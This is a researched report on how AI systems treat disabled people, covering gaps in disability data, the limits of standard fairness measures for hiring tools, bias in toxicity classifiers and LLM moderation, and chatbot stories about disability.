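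None of the data sets recorded religion, which, like health, is a category of data that the GDPR restricts. Governments often don't record it either. The US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act makes lenders report data on their loans to help expose discrimination, but the data do not include religion. Disability, by comparison, is easier to find in official statistics, and researchers who wanted to study disability and employment could start with sources such as the US employment survey.

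Data on sexual orientation is often missing for reasons that also apply to disability. Tomasev and colleagues mention collectors who don't ask, laws that restrict the data, and identities that change over time and don't fit fixed categories. They add that disclosure can be dangerous, particularly in countries that criminalize homosexuality. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' survey, 110 people declined to give their sexual orientation, nearly twice as many as declined to say whether they were disabled. But disabled people, unlike gay people, sometimes have a practical reason to disclose. In Signal49's survey, 54% of those who needed an accommodation said that was why they had told their employer about their disability.

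## Can standard fairness measures detect discrimination against disabled people?

An employer with complete and honest data on its applicants' disabilities would still need a way to tell whether its hiring software treats them fairly. The usual measures reduce each group to a single number and compare the numbers. This works best when the members of a group face similar obstacles, but the obstacles disabled people face often differ from one person to another.

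### Selection rates and equal opportunity

A group's selection rate is the number of its members selected divided by the number who applied. The simplest measure of fairness divides one group's rate by another's:

selection-rate ratio = selection rate of disabled applicants ÷ selection rate of non-disabled applicants

A ratio of 1 means equal rates, as statistical parity requires. Exact equality is rare, so US agencies have long allowed some difference. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), they generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, a disadvantage that the employer may have to justify. A smaller gap can still count as evidence if it is significant both statistically and in practice, and a larger one may not count if it comes from small numbers and could easily be due to chance.

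The four-fifths rule covers race, sex and ethnic groups. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. The Code of Federal Regulations excludes the Rehabilitation Act's disability provisions from the guidelines' scope, so an auditor who applies the rule to disability is using a rule of thumb made for other groups.

The federal government is also abandoning the guidelines. The law firm NT Lakis reports that the federal personnel office removed references to them from its regulations on July 31, 2026, after the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines conflict with Title VII, the main law against employment discrimination by race and sex. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC scheduled a final rule for November that would rescind its own part of the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact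 Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Auditors can still calculate the ratio even if the guidelines are rescinded.

Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed a different measure, equal opportunity, in 2016. It compares only the people who deserve to be selected:

P(selected | qualified, disabled) = P(selected | qualified, not disabled)

The left side is the probability that the tool selects an applicant, given that the applicant is qualified and disabled. If the tool selects 60% of qualified non-disabled applicants, it must also select 60% of qualified disabled ones. Unlike the selection-rate ratio, this measure isn't affected if a smaller share of disabled applicants hold a license the job requires.

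Employers can't easily tell which applicants were qualified, because they never see how the people they rejected would have performed. An employer might use a test score to decide who counts as qualified. But if the test doesn't work with a screen reader, blind applicants who rely on one will fail it and count as unqualified. Equal opportunity compares only qualified applicants, so a hiring tool can satisfy it while rejecting all of these blind applicants.

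### A tool that passes

In an invented example, a hiring tool selects 300 of 1,000 non-disabled applicants (30%) and 25 of 100 disabled applicants (25%). The ratio is 0.25 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.83, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule. The results look different when an auditor separates the disabled applicants by condition (ADHD is attention deficit hyperactivity disorder):

| Group | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Ratio to 30% | Chance of a result this low |
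|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All disabled applicants | 100 | 25 | 25% | 0.83 | 16% |
| Chronic illness | 60 | 20 | 33% | 1.11 | 76% |
| ADHD | 25 | 5 | 20% | 0.67 | 19% |
| Blind | 10 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 2.8% |
| Deaf | 5 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 17% |

The last column shows how often a tool would select this few people or fewer if it gave every applicant an independent 30% chance. Such a tool would reject each applicant with probability 0.7, so it would reject all ten blind applicants 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰) and all five Deaf applicants about 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

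The overall ratio of 0.83 is weak evidence of either bias or fairness. Chance would produce a rate this low about one time in six. The ratio could also mask bias against other disabled people, because it mostly reflects the 60 people with chronic illnesses, many of whom may have had no trouble with the tool. Their rate of 33% doesn't mean that the tool favors them, since they received only two more places than the 18 expected.

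Selecting none of ten blind applicants is a serious warning sign, but it isn't proof of bias. An auditor who checked twenty groups of ten would find at least one with no selections 44% of the time, even if the tool were unbiased. Blind applicants may also have some chance of selection, since a tool that selected a quarter of them in the long run would still reject all ten about 6% of the time. The cause of the rejections can't be determined from this figure alone. It might be an inaccessible test, a reaction to the word "blind", or a difference in qualifications.

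Zero out of five is the worst possible result for this group, yet it is far from statistically significant at the conventional 5% level. No statistical test on these five applicants could distinguish an unbiased tool from one that rejects every Deaf person.

The ADHD figure has the opposite problem. Its ratio of 0.67 fails the four-fifths rule, but an unbiased tool would produce a ratio that low or lower about one time in five. The rule therefore flags a gap that could easily be chance, while passing the group that contains the blind applicants.

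More generally, suppose a tool automatically rejects a share *s* of disabled applicants and treats the rest exactly like non-disabled applicants, selecting them at rate *r*. The selection rate for disabled applicants is (1 − *s*)*r*, so its ratio to the rate for non-disabled applicants is 1 − *s*. The tool passes as long as *s* is no more than 20%. An employer could reject every blind and Deaf applicant and still pass if they made up no more than a fifth of its disabled applicants.

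### Outliers

Trewin anticipated this problem in 2018 and warned that testing disabled people as one group can hide discrimination against some of them. Trewin considers it impractical to test every subgroup separately because data sets rarely contain enough people or enough detail about their disabilities. Trewin also objects that statistical parity does not account for genuine differences between groups.

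Trewin argues more broadly that disability differs from race and gender in a way that matters to machine learning, which finds patterns that many examples share. A model that accommodates every rare case may overfit, learning quirks of its training examples that don't recur elsewhere. Developers therefore prefer simpler models, whose predictions can be poor for unusual people. When researchers found that commercial face analysis systems made far more errors on Black women than on white men, IBM balanced its training data and cut the disparity roughly tenfold. Disability comes in so many forms and degrees that nobody could balance a data set for it in the same way.

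The best-known illustration is the simulation in which vehicle models became more confident in their error after training on more data about wheelchair users. In *We Count*, a talk at a workshop on machine learning and the web, Treviranus dates the first test to 2015. It simulated an encounter with a friend who pushes her wheelchair backward through intersections, effectively but erratically. Every model drove on, and the developers told Treviranus to come back once the models had been trained on more wheelchair users. She says the models were more confident the second time because they had learned from the new data that people in wheelchairs move forward.

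A calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose a model estimates the probability that a wheelchair user moves forward, in the direction they face, as (*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of wheelchair users in its data and *k* is the number who moved forward. If all of them moved forward, the estimate is 11/12, or 92%, after 10 people and 1,001/1,002, or 99.9%, after 1,000. When the woman backs into the road facing the sidewalk, the model trained on 1,000 people therefore puts the probability that she is about to leave the road at 99.9%. The extra data would still improve the model's average accuracy for wheelchair users, since nearly all of them do move forward, so a group measure would show improvement.

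The simulation is weak evidence about present-day vehicles. Every version of the story comes from Treviranus, who names no models and gives no figures. In a 2018 account quoted by Whittaker and colleagues, Treviranus can "only presume" why the models behaved as they did. A later retelling, This is HCD's *The Human Starburst*, adds that even oversampled data, in which rare cases appear more often than in real life, did not help. If the added cases had included people moving backward, they should have helped, so how to interpret this result depends heavily on what the developers added.

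Treviranus draws a more general conclusion from it, which the arithmetic of the hiring example supports better than the simulation does. Tools for detecting bias compare groups with clear boundaries, but Treviranus argues that disabled people have nothing in common in data except their distance from the average. *Outlier bias*, a study of software that locates curb ramps, similarly distinguishes systematic errors, the usual subject of research on bias, from errors that arise because a system can't handle exceptions. Comparing groups works well for finding systematic errors but poorly for finding errors caused by exceptions.

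Guidance from inclusivedesign.ca recommends a partial remedy, which is to report the worst accuracy for any subgroup next to the average. In the hiring example, this would immediately draw attention to the blind and Deaf applicants, but it would also raise false alarms, because very small groups often have extreme results by chance. According to the guidance, separate assessments for disabled people are necessary but insufficient, and AI shouldn't be relied on at all for people unlike those in its training data. Treviranus has also tried changing the training with a method nicknamed the "lawnmower of justice", which cuts the top off the bell curve so that a model can't succeed by learning only the most common cases. Treviranus calls it an early attempt and reports no measurements.

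Trewin may overstate how unusual disability is. Women and Black people also differ among themselves, and Whittaker and colleagues think the difficulty of categorizing disability should make researchers doubt the fixed categories they use for race and gender too. Disability probably differs from race and gender in degree, but the difference is large enough to matter. In the example above, an ordinary audit would put all 100 disabled applicants in one row, and the people most likely to have met a barrier would make up 15% of that row.

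### Changing a word

Individual fairness avoids the problem of small groups by comparing similar people. Trewin points out that an auditor can do this without knowing who is disabled, and suggests test suites that represent a wide range of disabled people. The easiest way to compare similar applicants is to change a word that indicates identity in one application and see if the result changes.

An audit that changes only the disability status in an applicant's file can't detect a barrier in the interface. Suppose a Deaf applicant scores 40 on a video interview without captions, but would score 90 if she could follow the questions. An auditor copies her file, changes "Deaf" to "hearing" and runs both versions through the hiring tool. Both contain the score of 40, so the tool rejects both, and the auditor finds no discrimination.

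The tool is a function *f*(*x*, *a*) of the evidence *x* and the stated identity *a*. Swapping the word "Deaf" for "hearing" tests whether *f*(*x*, Deaf) equals *f*(*x*, hearing) for the same *x*. This test can't detect the effect of the missing captions, because they had already lowered the interview score in *x*. To find that effect, the auditor has to keep the stated identity the same and add captions to the interview. If the applicant scores 40 without captions and 90 with them, the barrier accounts for the difference.

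Swapping words is a good way to test the narrower question of how a system reacts to the mention of a disability. Even for this question, methods designed for other groups don't always work. Researchers often signal race and gender through names instead of stating them, but no names indicate that a person is disabled. In *Identities are not Interchangeable*, Angelina Wang (2025) recalls that reviewers of an earlier paper still asked for its name-based analysis of race to be repeated for disability.

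### When equal treatment discriminates

Fairness tests usually treat identical conditions as the ideal, but these conditions may put disabled applicants at a disadvantage. Suppose a test has 40 questions and a limit of 30 minutes. A sighted applicant who takes 45 seconds per question finishes exactly on time and gets 36 right. A blind applicant who knows just as much needs 90 seconds per question with a screen reader, reaches question 20 and gets 18 right. The time limit halves the blind applicant's score, which would also be 36 if the limit were an hour.

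*Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, Basson and colleagues, 2019) gives similar examples from a workshop with disabled people, researchers and advocates. A rigid time limit makes students who process information slowly seem less capable than they are. If a job calls for verbal communication, a screening tool might reject a deaf candidate who uses an interpreter, even though the candidate could do the job with an accommodation.

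US law counts the refusal of a reasonable accommodation as discrimination, so the equal time limit could be illegal. Yet software that checks whether every applicant had the same conditions would pass the 30-minute limit and flag the extra half hour as unequal treatment. An auditor therefore needs to know which differences in treatment are accommodations, and also what the job involves, because some jobs require speed. An emergency dispatcher may have to read and respond within seconds, and extra time on a test of that skill would make the test less useful.

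### From one identity to another

Angelina Wang argues from such differences that researchers who carry a method from one form of discrimination to another should justify doing so each time. Papers on fairness often call the protected attribute *A*, give "race or gender" as examples, set *A* = 1 for the privileged group, and then use the same method whatever *A* stands for.

The paper gives several examples of transfers that went wrong. One well-known benchmark applied each of 16 stereotypes documented in earlier research to every group it covered, so it treats "Asians should not be in the STEM fields" as a stereotype, although people more often stereotype Asians as good at math. Another benchmark reached 450,000 prompts by combining about 600 demographic groups with 26 sentence templates and various descriptive terms, whether or not the combinations made sense.

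The law also varies by attribute. In the United States, courts review a government's use of racial categories most strictly, even when the aim is to correct past discrimination, and are more lenient about gender. A method that adjusts decisions according to a person's group may be legally risky for race, whereas the law requires some adjustments for disability.

Wang's strongest evidence is experimental. Hate speech detectors built for a particular kind of hatred outperform general ones, and a comparison of 19 methods for helping models cope with data unlike their training data gave inconsistent results across data sets and attributes. Wang acknowledges that very little of this evidence concerns disability, because most available research compares racism with sexism. The case for treating disability separately rests more on reasoning than on tests of the same method with disabled and non-disabled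 people.

The argument is also more moderate than the paper's title suggests. Wang accepts that some measures, such as wage gaps, work well for any group. Researchers often measure only what is easy to measure, so unless disability is added to an existing test, they may not test for disability discrimination at all.

Considering context can also shorten the list of groups to test, which partly answers Trewin's worry that there are too many. Wang concludes that, for an algebra tutoring chatbot, gender, race, age and learning ability matter most, with learning ability probably first, and that sexual orientation and marital status matter much less. An auditor of a hiring tool could likewise start from what the tool requires of people. For a timed test on a screen, the auditor would check whether it disadvantages screen reader users and people who read slowly. For a video interview, they would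 check the effect on Deaf applicants and people with speech impairments. This approach finds only the barriers that someone thinks of in advance, so it works better if disabled people help draw up the list.

The groups will still be small. New York City's rules for bias audits of hiring tools let auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. If the same rule applied to disability, an audit of the invented example could omit the blind applicants (0.9% of the 1,100) and the Deaf applicants (0.5%), but not those with ADHD (2.3%). With only ten blind applicants, watching one attempt the test would probably reveal more than the group's selection rate. Wang suggests supplementing the statistics with interviews and other qualitative evidence when groups are this small.

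### Fairness or justice

These critics all accept the goal of a system that treats disabled people fairly. Bennett and Keyes (2019), in *What is the Point of Fairness?*, consider that goal too narrow and call it "highly dangerous" to put fairness at the center of the discussion. In their view, a system can treat everyone equally and still strengthen institutions that harm disabled people.

One of the two case studies is software that diagnoses autism from children's facial expressions and movements. Its developers train it on children who already have a diagnosis, and doctors are less likely to recognize autism in girls and in children from ethnic minorities. The software may therefore miss the same children and keep them from getting support. A fairness researcher would add more of these children to the training data until the error rates matched across groups.

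Bennett and Keyes argue that this would not solve the main problem. The software would lend technical authority to psychiatrists' power to decide who counts as autistic and give patients even less say. It is also based on the assumption that an early diagnosis is good for a child, which they question because the label carries a stigma that has led to harmful therapies and even to killings of autistic children.

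Their other case is software that describes the world to blind people. Such systems recognize household objects less reliably in poor and non-Western homes, and more varied data could fix that. But users would still be handing over judgment to an expensive commercial product whose workings they can't inspect. The technology is also useful for surveillance, and its value to blind people could help justify that use.

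Bennett and Keyes draw on the scholar Anna Lauren Hoffmann, who argues that fairness treats disadvantage as the result of particular decisions, such as hiring, when it also comes from standards applied throughout a person's life. Their argument also applies to the hiring tool. Its developer could add captions, make the test work with screen readers and bring every group's selection rate to 30%, but the employer might still judge applicants by how much they resemble its current staff, few of whom are disabled, and offer jobs that disabled people can't keep without support. Bennett and Keyes want researchers to ask who holds power over whom, consider withholding some systems, and give priority to disabled people who are also marginalized in other ways. They don't offer a test for deciding when a system is just, so their proposal is harder to apply than a ratio.

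The main reply is that people can easily deny or overlook a harm that nobody has measured. Angelina Wang, who shares many of the criticisms of standard measures, notes that simply adding a label for a neglected group can make harm to it measurable and perhaps correctable. IBM reduced errors in its face analysis after outsiders measured them. Measurement can also challenge the idea that disabled people's disadvantages come from their bodies. If a Deaf applicant scores 40 in an interview without captions and 90 once captions are added, the employer can't blame the low score on her hearing.

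*US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60 years* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that the EEOC voted in July to propose ending the yearly reports on workers' race and sex that companies with at least 100 employees must file. The agency has used the reports to set enforcement priorities and in some investigations. Former Democratic commissioners and civil rights groups say it would lose a critical tool for finding patterns of discrimination. The agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, argues that the reports may promote stereotyping and encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify. Bennett and Keyes's objection to fairness is very different from Lucas's argument, but a researcher who stopped measuring group disparities because of their objection would lose the same kind of evidence.

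Bennett and Keyes describe fairness as "an improvement over inaction", so their disagreement with its defenders is mainly about priorities. They also have a point about the risks of measurement. Kamikubo and colleagues warn that data collected to reduce bias against disabled people could help others detect disabilities and then discriminate.

The seriousness of the disagreement depends on what a system distributes. People who apply for a job generally want it, so a tool that rejects them because of a barrier harms them, even if the employer has other faults. A diagnosis, by contrast, can bring support, stigma or both. Making autism software as accurate for girls as for boys helps girls only if being diagnosed helps them, and error rates don't measure whether it does.

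## How do content filters treat writing about disability?

Websites use content filters to remove abusive comments or to flag comments for a human moderator. Many filters rely on a toxicity classifier, a model that scores how abusive a text is. A filter can flag a harmless comment because it mentions a disability (a false positive), or let through abuse of disabled people (a false negative). Both errors can affect the same person. For example, a filter might hold back a woman's comment that she has a mental illness, then let through a reply accusing her of wanting attention.

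Much of the evidence comes from Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It scores short texts for toxicity from 0 to 1, and each website chooses the score at which it acts. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that the New York Times used it for reader comments.

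### Harmless sentences with high scores

In *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (2020), Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues at Google reported the scores that Perspective gave to some simple sentences. (NLP is natural language processing, the analysis of human language by computers.)

| Person or people described | "I am…" | "I will fight for…" |
|---|---|---|
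| No description | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Blind | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Deaf | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| With mental illness | 0.62 | 0.54 |

"I am a tall person" scored only 0.03, so adding a description doesn't raise the score by itself.

The usual effect is smaller than these scores suggest. In a larger test, Hutchinson and colleagues took 1,000 sentences from Reddit that contained "he" or "she", replaced the pronoun with each of 56 phrases for disabled people, and subtracted the original sentence's score from the new one. Phrases that American style guidelines recommend, such as "a person with dyslexia", raised the score by an average of 0.007. Phrases that the guidelines discourage, such as "a slow learner" or "an insane person", raised it by 0.057. Changing "I am a person" to "I am a deaf person" added 0.36, about fifty times the average for recommended phrases. This is probably because "I am a deaf person"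 contains almost nothing else for the classifier to judge, whereas the other words in an ordinary comment have more influence on its score.

If a website removes comments that score above 0.7, a rise of 0.007 affects only those that already scored between 0.693 and 0.7. But that rise is an average, and phrases for some types of disability raised scores more than others, even among the recommended phrases. The larger rise for discouraged phrases is only partly an error, since people do use "insane" as an insult, but it is an error when someone uses a discouraged phrase to describe themselves.

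Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023), in *Automated Ableism*, found larger effects in Toxic-BERT, a free classifier trained on comments that Jigsaw had released. They took sentences about disability from Twitter and Reddit and replaced "disability" or "disabled" with other terms. The average toxicity score was 0.48 with five disability terms common on social media, including "autistic", "deaf" and "mentally handicapped", and 0.08 with terms for non-disabled people, such as "neurotypical". A version trained on data from a Jigsaw competition to reduce unintended bias did better, but still averaged 0.25 for the disability terms and 0.06 for the non-disabled terms.

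Clinical terms such as "depression" and "hearing loss" scored only 0.10 in the original version and 0.07 in the later one. As in Hutchinson and colleagues' test, the wording mattered more than the subject. The average for the five common terms includes "physically handicapped" and "mentally handicapped", which many people now consider offensive, so it probably overstates the effect of a word like "deaf". In plainer sentences, such as "I have a deaf friend", the five terms added 0.06 in the original version and 0.10 in the later one.

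Venkit and colleagues found a similar pattern in four tools that rate how positive or negative a text is. One of them, TextBlob, scored "My neighbour is a tall person" as 0 (neutral) and "My neighbour is a blind person" as −0.5.

### Where the association comes from

Classifiers learn from comments that people have labeled as toxic or harmless. Hutchinson and colleagues examined a public collection of such comments from Jigsaw. Annotators had labeled 1,030 of the 4,889 comments that mentioned mental illness (21%) as toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. A classifier's best estimate of the chance that a comment was toxic would therefore rise from 8% to 21% if its only information were that the comment mentioned mental illness. That estimate would be right on average, but the increase would also apply to the 79% of these comments that were harmless.

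Comments about mental illness also mentioned homelessness, guns and drugs unusually often. Hutchinson and colleagues balanced the numbers of toxic and harmless comments before comparing the words, so a higher share of toxic comments alone can't explain the pattern. A classifier could therefore learn to connect mental illness with violence and addiction even from comments that nobody considered abusive.

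Hutchinson and colleagues call these patterns a likely explanation for the high scores, but they did not test it by training a classifier on different comments. The explanation is also weaker for deafness and blindness, because the collection had fewer than 100 comments for each of its other categories of disability. Everyday insults like "are you blind?" may have contributed to the high scores.

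Some of the association may come from the language models that developers build classifiers from. Hassan, Huenerfauth and Alm (2021), in *Unpacking the Interdependent Systems of Discrimination*, tested BERT, the Google model on which Toxic-BERT is based. They had it complete sentences such as "The deaf person develops…", then moved the predicted words into sentences about "the person" and used a sentiment tool to score those sentences from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The swap ensured that the word "deaf" itself could not affect the score.

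The average was −0.013 when the original sentence didn't mention disability and −0.088 when it did. This difference is statistically significant but small on a scale two points wide. Hassan and colleagues also looked for a combined effect of disability, race and gender. Adding either race or gender to a mention of disability made almost no difference, but sentences that mentioned all three averaged −0.030, closer to neutral than those that mentioned disability alone.

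### Abuse without slurs

Much ableist abuse contains no slur or threat. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2025) tested whether models recognize it, using 200 comments from Twitter, Reddit and disabled people's accounts in earlier research. The researchers classed 175 as ableist. Of these, 62 were explicit, such as slurs, and 113 were implicit, such as patronizing praise and intrusive questions. The other 25 were harmless to disabled people or unrelated to disability.

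The researchers recruited 190 people, 130 of them disabled, to rate the comments for toxicity and ableism on a ten-point scale. They also tested three toxicity classifiers and four LLMs. The averages were:

| Rater | Toxicity of ableist comments | Toxicity of other comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of other comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 2.55 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
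| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 2.44 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| Perspective | 3.34 | 1.90 | – | – |
| Microsoft's classifier | 3.39 | 1.34 | – | – |
| OpenAI's classifier | 4.03 | 2.21 | – | – |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 6.28 | 2.97 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Gemini (Google) | 5.32 | 1.92 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 6.50 | 2.53 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Llama (Meta) | 6.91 | 3.06 | 7.34 | 3.21 |

All seven systems rated the ableist comments as less toxic than disabled people did, though Llama's difference was small enough to be due to chance. The toxicity ratings from GPT-4, Gemini and Claude were closer to those of non-disabled people.

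The gap for the classifiers is hard to interpret because a Perspective score of 0.33 reflects the model's confidence that a comment is toxic, whereas a person who answers 7 out of 10 is judging how bad it is. (The paper's text also gives the classifiers' average as 2.46, which doesn't match its table.) A fairer comparison is how similarly the classifiers and disabled people rank the comments, where a correlation of 1 means an identical order. The correlation was 0.36 for Perspective, 0.56 for Microsoft's classifier and 0.57 for OpenAI's. The LLMs scored between 0.36 and 0.51, but only on the ableist comments, which is a harder test. By this measure, the classifiers were not clearly worse than the LLMs, and no system's ranking closely matched that of disabled people.

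Models had the most trouble with implicit comments. Disabled people rated "Wow your fashion sense is amazing even though you can't see" 8.4 for toxicity, while Gemini rated it 2.6. The comment has no hostile words, but it is insulting because it implies that blind people dress badly.

The LLMs also made the opposite error, overrating the ableism in a comment that explained why a common word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled people rated the comment 1.33 for ableism, but Claude gave it 6.6 and Llama 6.0. A filter based on the LLMs' ratings could remove a post that objects to abuse.

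The errors can change quickly from one version of a model to the next. In *Disability Across Cultures*, Phutane and Vashistha tested mostly newer LLMs on 100 of the same comments. Gemini's average ableism rating for the ableist comments rose from 5.49 in the earlier study to 9.32, far above the 6.47 from disabled Americans. The prompts and scales differed slightly between the studies, but not enough to explain a rise of nearly four points.

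The second study also included disabled people in India, who were much more tolerant of some comments. They rated "It's amazing how positive you are!" 1.63 for ableism, while disabled Americans rated it 5.28. The Indian participants rated comments about equally in English and Hindi, but the American LLMs did not. The models gave "What is wrong with you?" an average toxicity rating of 8.32 in English and 3.17 in Hindi, so a filter built on them would give Hindi speakers less protection.

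### Explanations and corrections

LLMs can generate explanations for flagging a comment, which a moderator could use to check the decision or pass on to the commenter. Phutane and colleagues showed 100 explanations to another 40 disabled people. The participants liked the short ones and agreed that the models recognized common forms of ableism, but many found the explanations vague, clinical or condescending.

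One comment claimed that a person with dyscalculia, a difficulty with numbers, would not succeed in science or engineering. GPT-4's explanation was that the comment discouraged the person and reinforced stereotypes, which one participant called "really generic". Another pointed out that many people with dyscalculia do succeed in these fields and that the comment ignored the support that could help them. Participants also caught mistakes. When a comment told someone to be happy for other people, Gemini's explanation was that the comment implied disabled people are selfish, which one participant said missed the point. Several participants wanted explanations that would teach the commenter something, and one described what the models wrote as "condemnation with no explanation".

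A later study, *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, had a more favorable result. Smith, Chilton and Bragg used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write seven short stories about disabled characters. They kept only stories that most of a small group of disabled readers found ableist. Then 110 disabled people, all with some training in diversity or disability, marked the ableist phrases, explained the problem and rewrote the sentences. GPT-4o did the same for the same stories.

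Just over 100 other disabled people compared the two sets, believing that both came from AI. They agreed with each set 72.3% of the time. Overall, 43.9% preferred GPT-4o's set, 23.4% preferred the human one, and the rest had no preference. The human set was slightly better at identifying ableist phrases in six of the seven stories, and GPT-4o's was better at correcting them in six. Participants found GPT-4o's set more consistent and easier to read, but valued the emotional depth of the human one.

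This is weak evidence that disabled people prefer an AI's explanations to those of other disabled people. The researchers had told the human annotators to write like a spell checker and leave out personal examples, a style close to the one Phutane and colleagues' participants disliked. They also used GPT-4o to draft summaries of the human answers, then edited the summaries by hand. The annotators often disagreed about which phrases were ableist, so the combined version did not represent any one person's view. Still, many disabled readers found GPT-4o's corrections useful, at least for stories. Stories are easier to correct than insulting compliments on social media, because removing the ableism from such a comment may leave nothing.

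### Tests of current moderation models

Perspective will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to a replacement, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to repeat Hutchinson and colleagues' test on Perspective. Even before the closure, a new test might give different results, because Jigsaw has retrained the model without always announcing it. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* cites researchers who rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version and found that the number labeled toxic fell by 49%.

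Websites are turning to LLMs that moderate content by applying a written policy, as Chance and Chang describe in *Policy Over Purpose* (2026). OpenAI's hate policy, for example, covers "disability status". Chance and Chang tested eight models on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted groups have partly reclaimed. None of the models reliably agreed with members of those groups about which uses were abusive. All three slurs concerned race, gender or sexuality. Some disabled activists have similarly reclaimed "crip", so the same problem could affect them, but the study didn't test this.

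Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, included disability in their 2024 audit of five commercial services. One measure was the chance that a service scores a hateful text higher than a harmless one, where 50% is no better than guessing. On machine-written statements, in samples where half the texts concerned disabled people, this was 93% for OpenAI, 82% for Perspective, 80% for Amazon, 68% for Microsoft and 41% for Google. Google's service wrongly flagged up to 99% of the harmless statements about Jewish and disabled people, the groups it treated worst.

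The same audit found that most services often missed implicit hate against disabled people. But the results vary too much between services to support a general claim that filters are worst on disability. For example, OpenAI's 93% was its best result for any of the eight groups on those statements. The researchers also swapped group names in otherwise identical sentences, but the standard set of sentences they used had no disability terms, and a second set had too few to give a reliable answer.

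The most recent test, from September 2026, filled that gap for explicit abuse. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, gave four LLMs from Chinese developers 421 English sentence templates, each completed with seven groups, including disabled people. The hateful ones were statements like "I have so much disdain for these women". For each group, they calculated an excess miss rate:

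excess miss rate = share of hateful sentences missed for this group − average share missed for the other six groups

All four models classified more than 95% of the test sentences correctly, with hateful and harmless sentences weighted equally. One model's excess miss rate for women was 8.3 percentage points, but no model's excess miss rate for disabled people differed clearly from zero.

These models, then, appear to catch open hatred of disabled people about as well as hatred of most other groups. The wording of a policy could change that. When Wang and Song added a definition of hate speech that did not list immigrants, one model missed 13 hateful statements about them that it had previously caught. A website whose policy left out disability might similarly miss hateful statements about disabled people.

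The templates don't include patronizing compliments or intrusive questions, which earlier models often missed. Moderation tools have also failed to detect harm in simulated hiring conversations about disabled applicants. None of these newer tests used posts by disabled people about their own lives, so they can't show whether filters still wrongly flag those posts.

### Posting about disability

A high score affects the commenter differently depending on how the website uses it. Hutchinson and colleagues describe three possibilities. If the site automatically removes high-scoring comments, disabled people lose more of theirs because they write about disability more often, and other readers see less about the subject. If the site uses scores to decide which comments moderators review first, a biased score may change how long a comment takes to appear. If the site warns people that their comment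 may seem toxic, a disabled person could get that warning for describing themselves.

These cases are hypothetical, but disabled people have reported real ones. *Lost in Moderation* cites research by Heung and colleagues in which the wrongful removal of posts about disability led people to censor themselves or use a site less. Heung and colleagues consider such removals a form of ableism.

Changing the threshold can't fix both the missed ableist comments and the harmless sentences wrongly flagged. In Phutane and colleagues' test, Perspective gave ableist comments an average score of about a third of the maximum. In a 2020 test, it gave "I am a deaf person" 0.44 out of 1. The tests used different versions of the model, so the comparison is rough, but a threshold low enough to flag the average ableist comment would also have flagged that sentence.

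*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found the same trade-off for hate speech on Twitter in general. Fully automatic moderation either removed many harmless tweets or missed much of the hate. The scores were more useful for choosing which tweets people should review, since about half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score. Moderators who start with the highest scores will find a lot of open hatred. They are less likely to reach an insulting compliment with a low score, so the person it was aimed at may have to report it and explain why it is ableist.

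## How do chatbots answer disabled people?

Content filters score what people write, whereas chatbots write the text themselves. A disabled person might ask a chatbot for a story about someone like them, or mention their disability while asking for other help, such as vacation advice. The main risk in a story is a stereotype, while vacation advice also has to be correct and useful to the person who asked.

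### Stories about disabled people

In *I wouldn't say offensive but*, Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues (2023) held 19 online focus groups in which 56 disabled people talked to a chatbot about disability. Twenty participants were blind, 19 had difficulty with mobility, and 11 had difficulty concentrating, remembering or making decisions (some had several disabilities). Each group started from prompts such as "Tell me a story about a person with disabilities doing their job", then asked follow-up questions and tried other wordings.

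When the prompt didn't name a disability, the chatbot most often wrote about wheelchair users. One group asked about invisible disabilities and got a story about a girl with no arms or legs. Characters were often sad or helpless. In one story, a man in a wheelchair can't cross the street because there is no ramp, so a little girl carries him. In another, a man with no legs is tired of being laughed at, becomes a comedian and earns enough to buy two new legs. One participant connected this pattern to the medical model.

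Participants called other stories inspiration porn, which presents disabled people as remarkable for ordinary achievements, mainly to make non-disabled people feel good. Some stories were wrong, such as one in which a character couldn't play basketball with his friends because he was in a wheelchair, although wheelchair basketball is an established sport.

Participants rarely called the stories offensive or toxic. They suggested 33 other terms for rating the stories, including "dehumanizing" and "violation of autonomy", so a toxicity classifier would probably have missed much of what they disliked. The study did not collect matching stories about non-disabled people, who also meet obstacles in fiction, so it can't show how much of the stories' gloom was specific to disability. The chatbot is also long out of date.

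### The same question with and without a disability

*AccessEval* makes the comparison that the focus groups lacked. Researchers at Oracle used GPT-4o to help write 234 questions that don't mention disability, and paired each with nine versions that do, one for each type of disability. The 2,106 pairs cover education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology. For example, "What should I know before going on a cruise?" is paired with a version that adds "as a traveler with mobility impairments".

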